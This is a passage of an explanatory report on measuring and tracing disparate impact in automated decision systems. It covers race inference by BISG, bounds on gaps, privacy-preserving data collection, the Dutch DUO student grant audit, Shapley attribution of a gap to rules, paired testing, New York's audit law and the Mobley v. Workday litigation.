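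The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data where this is "strictly necessary for the purpose of ensuring bias detection and correction". A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also keep the special-category data secure, not pass it on, and delete it after correcting the bias. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that lawyers are still unsure how the exception fits with the GDPR. The 2024 wording does not cover organisations that use a system somebody else built. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to these organisations and to AI systems that are not high-risk.

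### Inferring race from surname and address

American regulators and lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and on where people live. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used it to check lenders, and according to Chen and colleagues it supported a $98 million fine against a large car loan company. The calculation has four steps.

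1. Look up the person's surname and find what share of the people with that name belong to each group.
2. For each group, find what share of all its members live in the person's neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For group g, surname s and neighbourhood n, this gives

P(g | s, n) = P(g | s) P(n | g) / Σₕ P(h | s) P(n | h),

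where the sum covers all the groups.

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.004 per cent of all members of group A and 0.001 per cent of all members of group B. Multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood percentage gives 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 for A and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0025, gives an 80 per cent chance that the applicant belongs to A and a 20 per cent chance of B.

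The second step uses the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood, rather than the neighbourhood's make-up. Suppose group A has 10 million members nationally and group B has 100 million, and the neighbourhood contains 400 people from A and 1,000 from B. Most of the applicant's neighbours belong to B, but the applicant probably belongs to A, because the applicant's surname is far more common in A than in B.

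BISG assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within each group, so that members of group A with the applicant's surname are as likely to live in the neighbourhood as other members of A. The assumption can fail if, for example, families from one country share a set of surnames and settle in the same few towns. If members of A with the applicant's surname were only half as likely as other members to live in the neighbourhood, the odds would be two to one instead of four to one, and the correct probability would be 67 per cent.

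### Labels and weights

To estimate the gap between groups from each person's probability of membership, analysts usually assign people to a group if their probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, and leave out everyone else. Researchers had noticed that this tends to exaggerate disparities, and Chen and colleagues explained why.

They imagine a lender with 200 applicants in two areas. The richer area has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer area has 30 from A and 70 from B. The analyst knows only where people live, so a threshold of 0.5 labels everyone in the richer area A and everyone in the poorer area B. The first two policies in the table are theirs, and the third reverses the second. Each gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

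| Lending policy | Approved, richer area | Approved, poorer area | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income counts | A 70 of 70, B 30 of 30 | A 0 of 30, B 0 of 70 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B does better than A within each area | A 49 of 70, B 24 of 30 | A 6 of 30, B 21 of 70 | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| A does better than B within each area | A 56 of 70, B 21 of 30 | A 9 of 30, B 14 of 70 | 30 | 54 | 22 |

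Labels exaggerate the gap in all three cases because the labelling mistakes are related to the lender's decisions. The members of B whom the analyst mislabels as A live in the richer area, where the lender approves most people, so their approvals count towards A's rate. The members of A in the poorer area, whom the lender mostly rejects, count towards B's rate.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights. Each person in the richer area then counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives the right answer under the first policy, where neighbours receive the same treatment whatever their group. If neighbours from different groups have different approval rates, the weighted estimate is wrong. For large samples, the error in the estimated approval rate of group g is

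−E[Cov(1(g), Y | Z)] / P(g),

where Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, 1(g) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and Z is the information behind the probabilities. The covariance is positive where the group's members do better than their neighbours. The weighted method spreads this advantage over everyone in the area, and so understates it.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. The public data leaves out surnames, so they estimated race from only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent and made the overstatement worse. Chen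 and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because two opposite errors happened to offset each other in this data.

The true gap lies between the two estimates for the mortgages and the third policy, but under the second policy both estimates are too high. Reporting both therefore does not guarantee a range that contains the true gap.

Errors in inferring group membership make a gap look smaller if they are unrelated to the decision. Suppose a program infers sex from first names and labels 80 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men as women. An employer accepts 300 women and 700 men and rejects 500 of each, so the true selection rates are 37.5 per cent for women and 58.3 per cent for men, a gap of 21 points. The program labels 310 of those accepted and 450 of those rejected as women, so the measured gap is only 15 points.

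*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates how many members of a group a sample contains without trying to label each person correctly. The simplest version corrects the count for the program's known error rates. Among those accepted, 31 per cent are labelled "woman", so the corrected figure is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30, which is the true share. The same correction gives 50 per cent among those rejected. It works only if the error rates are the same for those accepted and those rejected. In the lending example they are very different. Under the first policy, the labels are wrong for every member of B whom the lender approves and for none of those it rejects.

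Inferring group membership can also make proxies inside a model harder to find. Even well-calibrated probabilities pull the estimated share of a group in any region towards the average, so a variable that strongly reveals membership can appear harmless. Sharma therefore lowers the test's threshold when a lender has inferred people's groups.

### The range of possible gaps

An analyst can work out every gap that is consistent with the data instead of choosing one estimate. Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou developed this approach in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

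Under the second policy above, the lender approved 73 of 100 applicants in the richer area, where 70 of the 100 belong to A according to the census. If all 27 rejections fell on members of A, the lender approved 43 of them. If all 27 fell on members of B, it approved all 70 members of A. In the poorer area, anywhere from 0 to 27 of the 27 approvals could have gone to the 30 members of A. Across both areas, the lender therefore approved between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of A, and the rest of the 100 approvals went to B. The true gap could be anywhere from −14 to 94 points.

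For one neighbourhood, or any other set of people who look the same to the analyst, the general rule is

max(0, y + a − 1) ≤ share who are both approved and in A ≤ min(y, a),

where y is the approval rate there and a is group A's share of the people.

A range of 108 points is too wide to be of much use, but it shows how much of any single estimate comes from assumptions. Under the first policy, the same calculation gives exactly 40 points, because everyone in an area gets the same decision. Ranges are narrow when the available information nearly determines either the person's group or the decision. Adding surnames to addresses helps because it makes a person's group easier to predict.

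Analysts can also narrow the range by making explicit assumptions. If the approval rates of neighbours from different groups never differ by more than 10 points, the gap under the second policy must be between 10 and 27 points. Critics can then debate whether the 10-point limit is realistic, which is more productive than debating whether BISG is "accurate".

An auditor can sometimes measure the gap exactly for an automated rule, which is rarely possible for human decisions. The auditor needs to know all the rule's inputs and each group's share of the people with every combination of inputs. This is enough because everyone with the same inputs gets the same decision.

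### Getting the data without giving it to the decision-maker

The simplest alternative to inference is a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. Half of the approved applicants in each group answer the survey, but only a quarter of the rejected applicants from A and a tenth of those from B do, perhaps because those from B trust the lender less. Among those who answer, the approval rate is 75 per cent for A and 77 per cent for B, so the survey hides the actual gap of 20 points. Asking people before they know the result would remove some of this bias, but not the part that comes from distrust of the lender.

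A trusted third party can hold the group data instead. The organisation sends it the list of decisions, and the third party matches them to its own records and returns only totals, so the organisation never learns anyone's group. But the third party sees both the decisions and the group data, so it needs a legal basis for holding the data and strong security. Someone also has to check whether the people it fails to match are mostly from one group.

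Encrypted computation removes the need for any one party to see everything. In a simple version, an applicant records 1 for a woman or 0 for a man and splits the number into two parts. A woman might pick the random number 731, give it to the employer and give 270 to a civil rights organisation. The total is 1,001, and if both sides drop the thousands, it is 1. Neither number reveals anything alone. The employer tells the organisation which application numbers it accepted, each side adds up its own parts for those applications, and the two totals together give the number of women accepted. (With more than 999 applicants, they would use larger numbers.)

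The method fails if the two sides pool individual records, and a total for a very small group can still reveal somebody's identity. Encryption also cannot make people answer, or answer truthfully. It protects the data only after people have provided it, so the method has the same problem of missing replies as a survey.

A national statistics office can avoid that problem if it already has official registers that record people's origins. It can link every decision to those registers and publish counts too coarse to identify anyone. The best-documented example concerns Dutch student grants.

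### The Dutch student grant checks

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. The Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether these students lived at the address they gave. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a short hand-written rule to decide whom to check first. The rule gave students higher scores if they were in vocational education, younger, or registered close to their parents.

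Holstege and colleagues reproduce the scoring table, in which a 21-year-old registered 3 kilometres from the parental home started with 65 points. The rule multiplied this by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, giving 78, or by 0.8 for university, giving 52. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". The rule also slightly adjusted the scores of some students whose registration had begun at a younger age. DUO staff then went through the lists, starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to investigate.

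In June 2023, journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students from ethnic minorities. Of 376 cases handled by the 32 lawyers they spoke to, 97 per cent involved such students, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. That figure couldn't measure the gap, because students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of those DUO checked. DUO had no record of students' origins. Investigators at first had to rely on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The accounting firm PwC compared migration figures by postcode and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

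In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's files to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It supplied counts for 1,401 groups of students, such as those of a given age, education and distance from home. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld any group smaller than ten. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, analyses these counts.

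Of the 248,650 students with the grant in February 2014, 22 per cent had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were

- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk score,
- 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, and
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

DUO selected 2,810 students that year, or 1.1 per cent. The figures imply that it selected about 3.2 per cent of students with a non-European background and 0.5 per cent of those of Dutch origin. If an auditor had applied the four-fifths rule to the percentages of students not selected, the ratio would have been 0.97 and the process would have passed.

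The rule's criteria explain the difference in scores. Students with a non-European background made up 63 per cent of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13 per cent of those at university. They made up 42 per cent of those living within a kilometre of their parents (but not at the same postcode) and 11 per cent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because students over 25 were more likely to have a non-European background and received lower scores, but it did not cancel out the effect of the other two criteria.

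The staff's selections then widened the gap. Among students with a high-risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that the cause may be their instructions, which excluded student houses from visits, for example. Its study did not examine how the staff made their choices.

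An audit of the scores alone would have missed the problem in 2019. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a high-risk score that year, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected. DUO did not know the parents' address for many of these students, and the rule gave an "unknown" distance a score of zero. Children of migrants, whose parents' address DUO usually knew, were still overrepresented among the high scores.

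The linked data can't show whether one group misused the grant more often. Random checks would have shown this, but the samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small. The ratios above imply that selected students of Dutch origin were about twice as likely to be cleared after a visit as those with a non-European background. This could mean that misuse was more common among the latter group or that inspectors judged them more harshly, and Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits. Statistics Netherlands counts people whose grandparents migrated as being of Dutch origin, so the figures can't show whether this group was also checked more often.

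The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024 and later that year announced €61 million in compensation. The latest plan, which DutchNews.nl puts at €80 million, will pay €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit and €2,000 each to 10,000 who lost part of their grant or faced other penalties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria came from "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification, DataGuidance reports. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) stresses that the system also disadvantaged vocational students, whatever their origin.

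DUO now chooses whom to visit at random, according to its website. Random checks fall equally on every group, and enough of them would provide the missing evidence on misuse. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, as Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports.

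### Searching for disadvantaged clusters

Most auditors don't have a statistics office to help them. Holstege and colleagues used the DUO data to test a tool that searches for badly treated sets of people without data on group membership. It needs only each person's other characteristics and a number for how the system treated them, here whether the rule labelled them high-risk.

1. The tool starts with everyone in a single cluster.
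2. It picks the cluster in which treatment varies most and splits it in two, putting people with similar characteristics together.
3. It keeps the split if at least one part is treated as badly as the original cluster or worse, and both parts are large enough.
4. It repeats the process until no acceptable split remains.
5. It compares each cluster with everyone else, using data that it set aside at the start.

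The last step guards against chance findings. In simulations where treatment did not differ between clusters, Holstege and colleagues still found substantial differences in the data used to form the clusters, but these disappeared in fresh data. They also apply the Bonferroni correction.

For 2014, the tool found three clusters among the 214,599 students with a known risk score. Holstege and colleagues then used the counts from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

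| Cluster | Share of students | High-risk score | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The tool found the cluster with the most high-risk scores without knowing anyone's origin, and the statistics office supplied the finding that this cluster also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. This is weaker evidence for the tool than it seems, because the clusters used the same three characteristics as DUO's rule and were almost bound to separate students with high scores from those with low ones. Anyone who read the scoring table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would get high-risk scores most often.

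The tool should be more useful when a model is too complicated for anyone to see directly who does badly, or when the tool is applied to characteristics that the model does not use. Even then, it can only suggest where to look. An auditor who finds that a system often rejects people in a certain cluster still needs a survey, a census table or a statistics office to find out who those people are.

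## Tracing a gap to a particular rule

A gap in the final results doesn't show which rule produced it. Recruitment software might check qualifications, look for breaks in employment, score a questionnaire and rank the remaining applicants, and perhaps only one of these steps disadvantages women. The employer needs to know which step it is to fix the problem, and a plaintiff in the United States usually has to identify it to win.

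### A particular practice and a causal link

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit argued that the state had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it set a "robust causality requirement" to protect defendants from liability for racial disparities they did not create. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the non-profit because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

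Kim and Eisler (2026) write in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the need to name a particular practice has been the most persistent obstacle in disparate impact doctrine. Their main example is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a lawsuit over pay and promotion on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Thousands of managers had made those decisions in their own ways, and the Supreme Court found no common practice that would let the women sue together.

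Looking at each step can also help plaintiffs, because a fair final total does not excuse a discriminatory step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. About 54 per cent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who had passed, promoting 23 per cent of all Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of all white candidates. It argued that this result was a complete defence. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, holding that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting some Black candidates did not make up for the exam's effect on those who had failed it.

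Justice Powell replied in dissent that a disparate impact claim depends on comparing groups, so the group's final result should count. He also pointed out that an employer could escape the ruling by merging the test result with other factors in a single decision. Much software merges factors this way. If a court treats a whole model as one practice, the final total is the only result to compare.

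### Pass rates at each stage

If a system applies its rules in sequence, an analyst with access to its records can calculate a pass rate for each rule. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply.

| | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 900 | 630 | 90% | 63% | 0.70 |
| Rule 2 | 720 | 504 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
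| Rule 3 | 360 | 252 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The system selects 36 per cent of group A and 25.2 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, here 0.70 × 1.00 × 1.00, so the first rule accounts for the whole gap. In other systems, several rules each contribute to the gap. Three rules with a ratio of 0.90 each would meet the four-fifths benchmark separately, but their combined ratio of 0.73 would fall below it.

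The denominator of each pass rate must be the number of people who reached that stage. If the analyst divided by all the original applicants, rule 3 would appear to favour group A, although it treats the two groups alike. The records therefore have to show who reached each stage. Some software checks every rule at once but stores only the first reason for rejection, so the order the programmer chose determines which rule is recorded as the cause.

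### Running the system without a rule

Deleting rule 1 would not necessarily close the gap, even though the rule accounts for the whole ratio. The 100 people from group A and 370 from group B whom it used to exclude would now be subject to rules 2 and 3, and the result depends on how many from each group pass them.

| How the newly admitted people fare | Selected, A | Selected, B | Impact ratio |
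|---|---|---|---|
| They pass rules 2 and 3 at the same rates as everyone else | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Half pass rule 2, and a fifth of those pass rule 3 | 370 | 289 | 0.78 |
| None of them gets through | 360 | 252 | 0.70 |

The middle case could arise if rule 1 rejected people with employment gaps and rule 3 required a reference from a recent manager, which people with gaps often lack. Removing rule 1 would lower the ratio from exactly 1.00 to 0.89 at rule 2 and 0.87 at rule 3. Those rules had looked harmless because rule 1 had already removed most of the people they would have rejected.

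The analyst can find out which case applies by running the system again.

1. Take the original applications and check that the system reproduces its original decisions.
2. Switch off one rule and run all the later stages.
3. Compare the groups' new selection rates with the old ones.
4. Switch the rule back on and repeat the process for the next rule.

Removing a rule and rerunning the system shows the rule's effect only on the automated part of the process. If the last stage is an interview, nobody knows how the additional people who reach it would have done. If the number of places is fixed, each person who gets in displaces someone else, so the analyst has to repeat the whole selection rather than add the newly admitted people to the total.

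Removing a feature from a trained model can mean two things. The analyst can give everyone the same value for the feature and leave the model unchanged, which shows how much the model depends on it. Or the analyst can retrain the model without the feature, which shows what the organisation would probably use instead. The results may differ a lot, because a retrained model may rely more on other proxies.

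### Dividing a gap among overlapping rules

Removal can also give a misleading answer when two rules exclude many of the same people. Suppose a landlord rejects applicants who have a low credit score or have spent less than two years at their current address. The table shows how many of 1,000 applicants in each group the landlord would reject under each combination of rules.

| Rules in force | Rejected, A | Rejected, B | Gap |
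|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Credit score only | 80 | 260 | 18 points |
| Time at address only | 70 | 220 | 15 points |
| Both | 100 | 280 | 18 points |

With both rules in force, the gap is 18 points. Dropping the address rule leaves it unchanged, and dropping the credit rule reduces it by only 3 points. Removing the rules one at a time therefore accounts for 3 of the 18 points, while adding each one alone to an empty system accounts for 33.

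The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives shares that add up correctly. The analyst introduces the rules in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the gap when it comes in, and averages the changes. For rule i among n rules, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every combination of the other rules, |S| is the number of rules in it, and v(S) is the gap when only those rules are in force. The credit rule adds 18 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 10.5. The address rule adds 15 points or none, an average of 7.5. The two shares add up to 18.

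With 20 rules there are more than a million combinations, so analysts usually estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. The same arithmetic works for features in a model.

A Shapley share allocates responsibility but does not predict what would happen if the organisation dropped the rule. The address rule's share is 7.5 points, but dropping that rule alone would change nothing. The landlord would have to relax both rules to bring the gap below 15 points. The calculation also ignores how one feature influences another, and accounting for that requires a causal model.

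These methods can trace a gap only within a system the analyst can run. Chien and colleagues describe "cascading" bias, in which one score becomes an input to others. A credit score that reflects past discrimination in lending may affect decisions about housing, insurance and jobs. An analyst with access only to a landlord's software could trace the gap to the credit score, but would need the credit bureau's data to trace it further. Chien and colleagues found that investigators lack established methods for following a disparity through such a chain.

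### Testing a system from outside

Applicants, journalists and campaigners rarely have access to the system, but they can send it applications and observe the results. In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for one detail. Civil rights groups have long sent pairs of people to enquire about the same flat. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that testers who receive false information about housing may sue. Kim and Eisler cite a 2020 federal court decision that auditing websites with fictitious profiles did not violate the main US law against computer hacking.

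Many paired tests of hiring change only the applicant's name, to suggest a different sex or ethnicity. These tests detect disparate treatment well, but they can miss a neutral rule. The employment-gap filter from earlier sections would treat "Emily" and "Greg" identically, because either both résumés would contain a gap or neither would. A thousand such pairs would show no difference, although the filter rejects a much larger share of women than of men.

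To detect a neutral rule, the tester has to vary the suspected criterion and then find out how common it is in each group. For example, the tester could send pairs of résumés with and without a seven-month gap and find that the system rejects every résumé with the gap. A labour survey might then show that 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men in the relevant workforce have such a gap. Applied to that workforce, the filter would pass 70 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men.

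A tester with no particular criterion in mind can instead send synthetic applications that reproduce each group's mix of schooling, careers and addresses. The reliability of the results depends on the quality of the data used to create the applications. If the tester generates each characteristic separately, the sample will lose combinations that occur in real life, and a model may depend on those combinations.

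A large test does not make up for a weak design. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned sex and race to about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, then had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

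Random assignment makes this strong evidence that those models responded to the names. It also gives the résumés of Black and white candidates the same qualifications on average, which removes the differences that cause a neutral rule to affect groups unequally. A model that marked down every employment gap or little-known college would have affected all groups in the experiment equally.

### Auditing one decision at a time

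Barach's method, published in August 2026, is meant to identify the individual decisions behind a gap. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their close proxies, changes them to the advantaged group's values, and scores the application again. The change in score measures how much those attributes affected the decision. If the new score crosses the cut-off, a person reviews the decision. The auditor only needs to be able to query the system.

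Barach tested this on a model that predicted high income from census data, treating a favourable prediction as progress to the next stage of hiring. Changing the attributes reversed 8 per cent of the decisions. Fewer than 1 per cent were rejections that became acceptances, which Barach calls harmed decisions. Reviewing the 5 per cent of cases with the largest changes in score found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, while selecting people for review by group found 6 per cent.

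Ranking applications by the size of the change in score placed a reversed decision above an unreversed one 96 per cent of the time. This is partly to be expected, because the same change determines whether a decision counts as reversed. An auditor who has scored each application twice already knows which decisions changed. The explanations are also approximate. One woman's score rose by 38 points when the auditor changed the attributes, but the three factors listed as the cause added up to only 21.5 points.

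The model in this test used sex, race and age directly, so it was not facially neutral. After Barach corrected every reversed decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.80. The remaining gap came from education, working hours and type of employer, which Barach had classed as merit. For a neutral rule, the result therefore depends on the auditor's list. If the list contains only sex, the method flags none of the employment-gap filter's rejections. If it also contains employment gaps, the method flags all 180 people rejected, including 60 men.

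Barach trained the models in the study and had no access to commercial hiring systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often those systems make such decisions.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio.

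The published figures cover the tool as a whole. An employer would see from a ratio of 0.70 that something was wrong, but would still need a stage-by-stage or removal analysis to find the rule responsible. The audits also leave out age and disability.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

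The latest official review, an audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a fine is unlikely to deter employers if the city seldom looks for violations. Relying on complaints also works badly when applicants don't know that software has assessed them.

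### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet established what the practice is or who has data about it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications, in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use the software and was rejected for all of them. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

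Workday did not employ anyone in these jobs, so the plaintiffs had to explain why it should be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of the decision to the software. Workday would not be liable as an agent if the software only carried out an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet would.

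In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group, known as a collective. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), they must eventually prove that a specific practice caused a significant disparate impact. Lin treated Workday's "AI recommendation system" as a "unified policy" that affected all of them. The collective covers applicants whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended, if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

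This decision was preliminary and based mainly on the plaintiffs' allegations. Lin left Workday free to show later that its AI does not operate in a unified way. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, notes that in one opinion the court mentions four separate tools but mostly refers to the "AI recommendation system" without defining it. Workday failed to get the collective reduced in July 2025, according to Law360's running case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

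The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have had trouble getting the data they would need to trace a gap. They asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday still had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, PYMNTS reports.

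Beeler also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give customers ownership of the data, so Workday lacked the control that discovery rules require. A year earlier, Lin had noted that the same contracts let Workday access applicants' data under a court order, and thought Workday could probably use that access to notify members of the collective.

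Two rulings in the summer of 2026 let the case continue. On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In the latest ruling, on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360 reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that only existing employees can bring such claims.

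On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of nationwide classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that the software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications, so rejections are common for everyone.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Its arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are largely about tracing:

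- The challenged tools are three different features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.
- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them.
- For most members of the collective, there is no evidence that any feature scored them.
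- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

Workday's last argument resembles a weak removal test. Most applications end in rejection or silence, so a few people's recollections could hardly reveal a difference. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' pass rates at the same employers before and after those employers switched on a feature. If applicants over 40 passed at 0.95 times the younger applicants' rate before the feature was switched on and 0.70 times afterwards, with no other change in the jobs or applicants, the feature would probably be the cause. But this test would require the age data that the plaintiffs' expert lacked.

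The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether any Workday feature has a disparate impact.

### Whether algorithms are easier to test than people

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law works better for algorithms than for the human decision-makers it was designed for. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood, fatigue or the order they arrive in, while an algorithm applies the same criteria every time. Even a language model that varies its answers at random produces a stable pattern over many cases. An analyst can also rerun an algorithm with different inputs or test a proposed replacement on the same applicants, neither of which is possible with a manager's judgment.

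A plaintiff can compare a complex model's results for different groups without knowing how the model works inside. This is one answer to the common objection that such models are black boxes, and another is that human judgment is at least as opaque. At the next step of the legal test, a company that can't explain its own model will struggle to prove that the model is related to the job.

Many legal scholars have been less optimistic. Kim and Eisler cite Pauline Kim, who wrote in 2017 that the doctrine was "a poor fit" for data-driven employment decisions, and Ifeoma Ajunwa, who argued in 2021 that opacity and trade secrets obstruct people who try to bring claims. Chien and colleagues add that companies may keep poor records or withhold them, and that investigators may have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and logs.

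Kim and Eisler's argument is persuasive for a fixed model that an analyst can run on a realistic set of applicants whose groups are known. But many systems in use combine several models with each customer's settings and a recruiter's judgment, so the whole process may be no more uniform than the decisions of Wal-Mart's managers. Kim and Eisler cite the "unified policy" in the Workday case as an example of the identifiable practice missing from the Wal-Mart case. But so far the judge has decided only that the plaintiffs substantially alleged such a policy, and Workday is now contesting it.

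Kim and Eisler concede that their theory has not led to a wave of successful lawsuits, and they blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, or which one, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler consider obstacles in court, such as trade secret objections, secondary to this failure to detect discrimination. The Workday case suggests that they underestimate those obstacles. Its plaintiffs knew which company's software to challenge and had been litigating for three years, but still lacked the data to measure a gap by age.

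They propose letting testers sue over algorithms, requiring employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators a right to see aggregate results without seeing source code. Testers could establish how a system treats a given criterion, but not how many real applicants in each group it affects. Reporting would supply those numbers. Chien and colleagues note, for example, that applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited a regulator's research based on mortgage lenders' reports. To help trace a gap to a particular rule, the reports would also have to show how many people from each group reached and passed each stage.

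## Separating the rule's effect from real differences between groups

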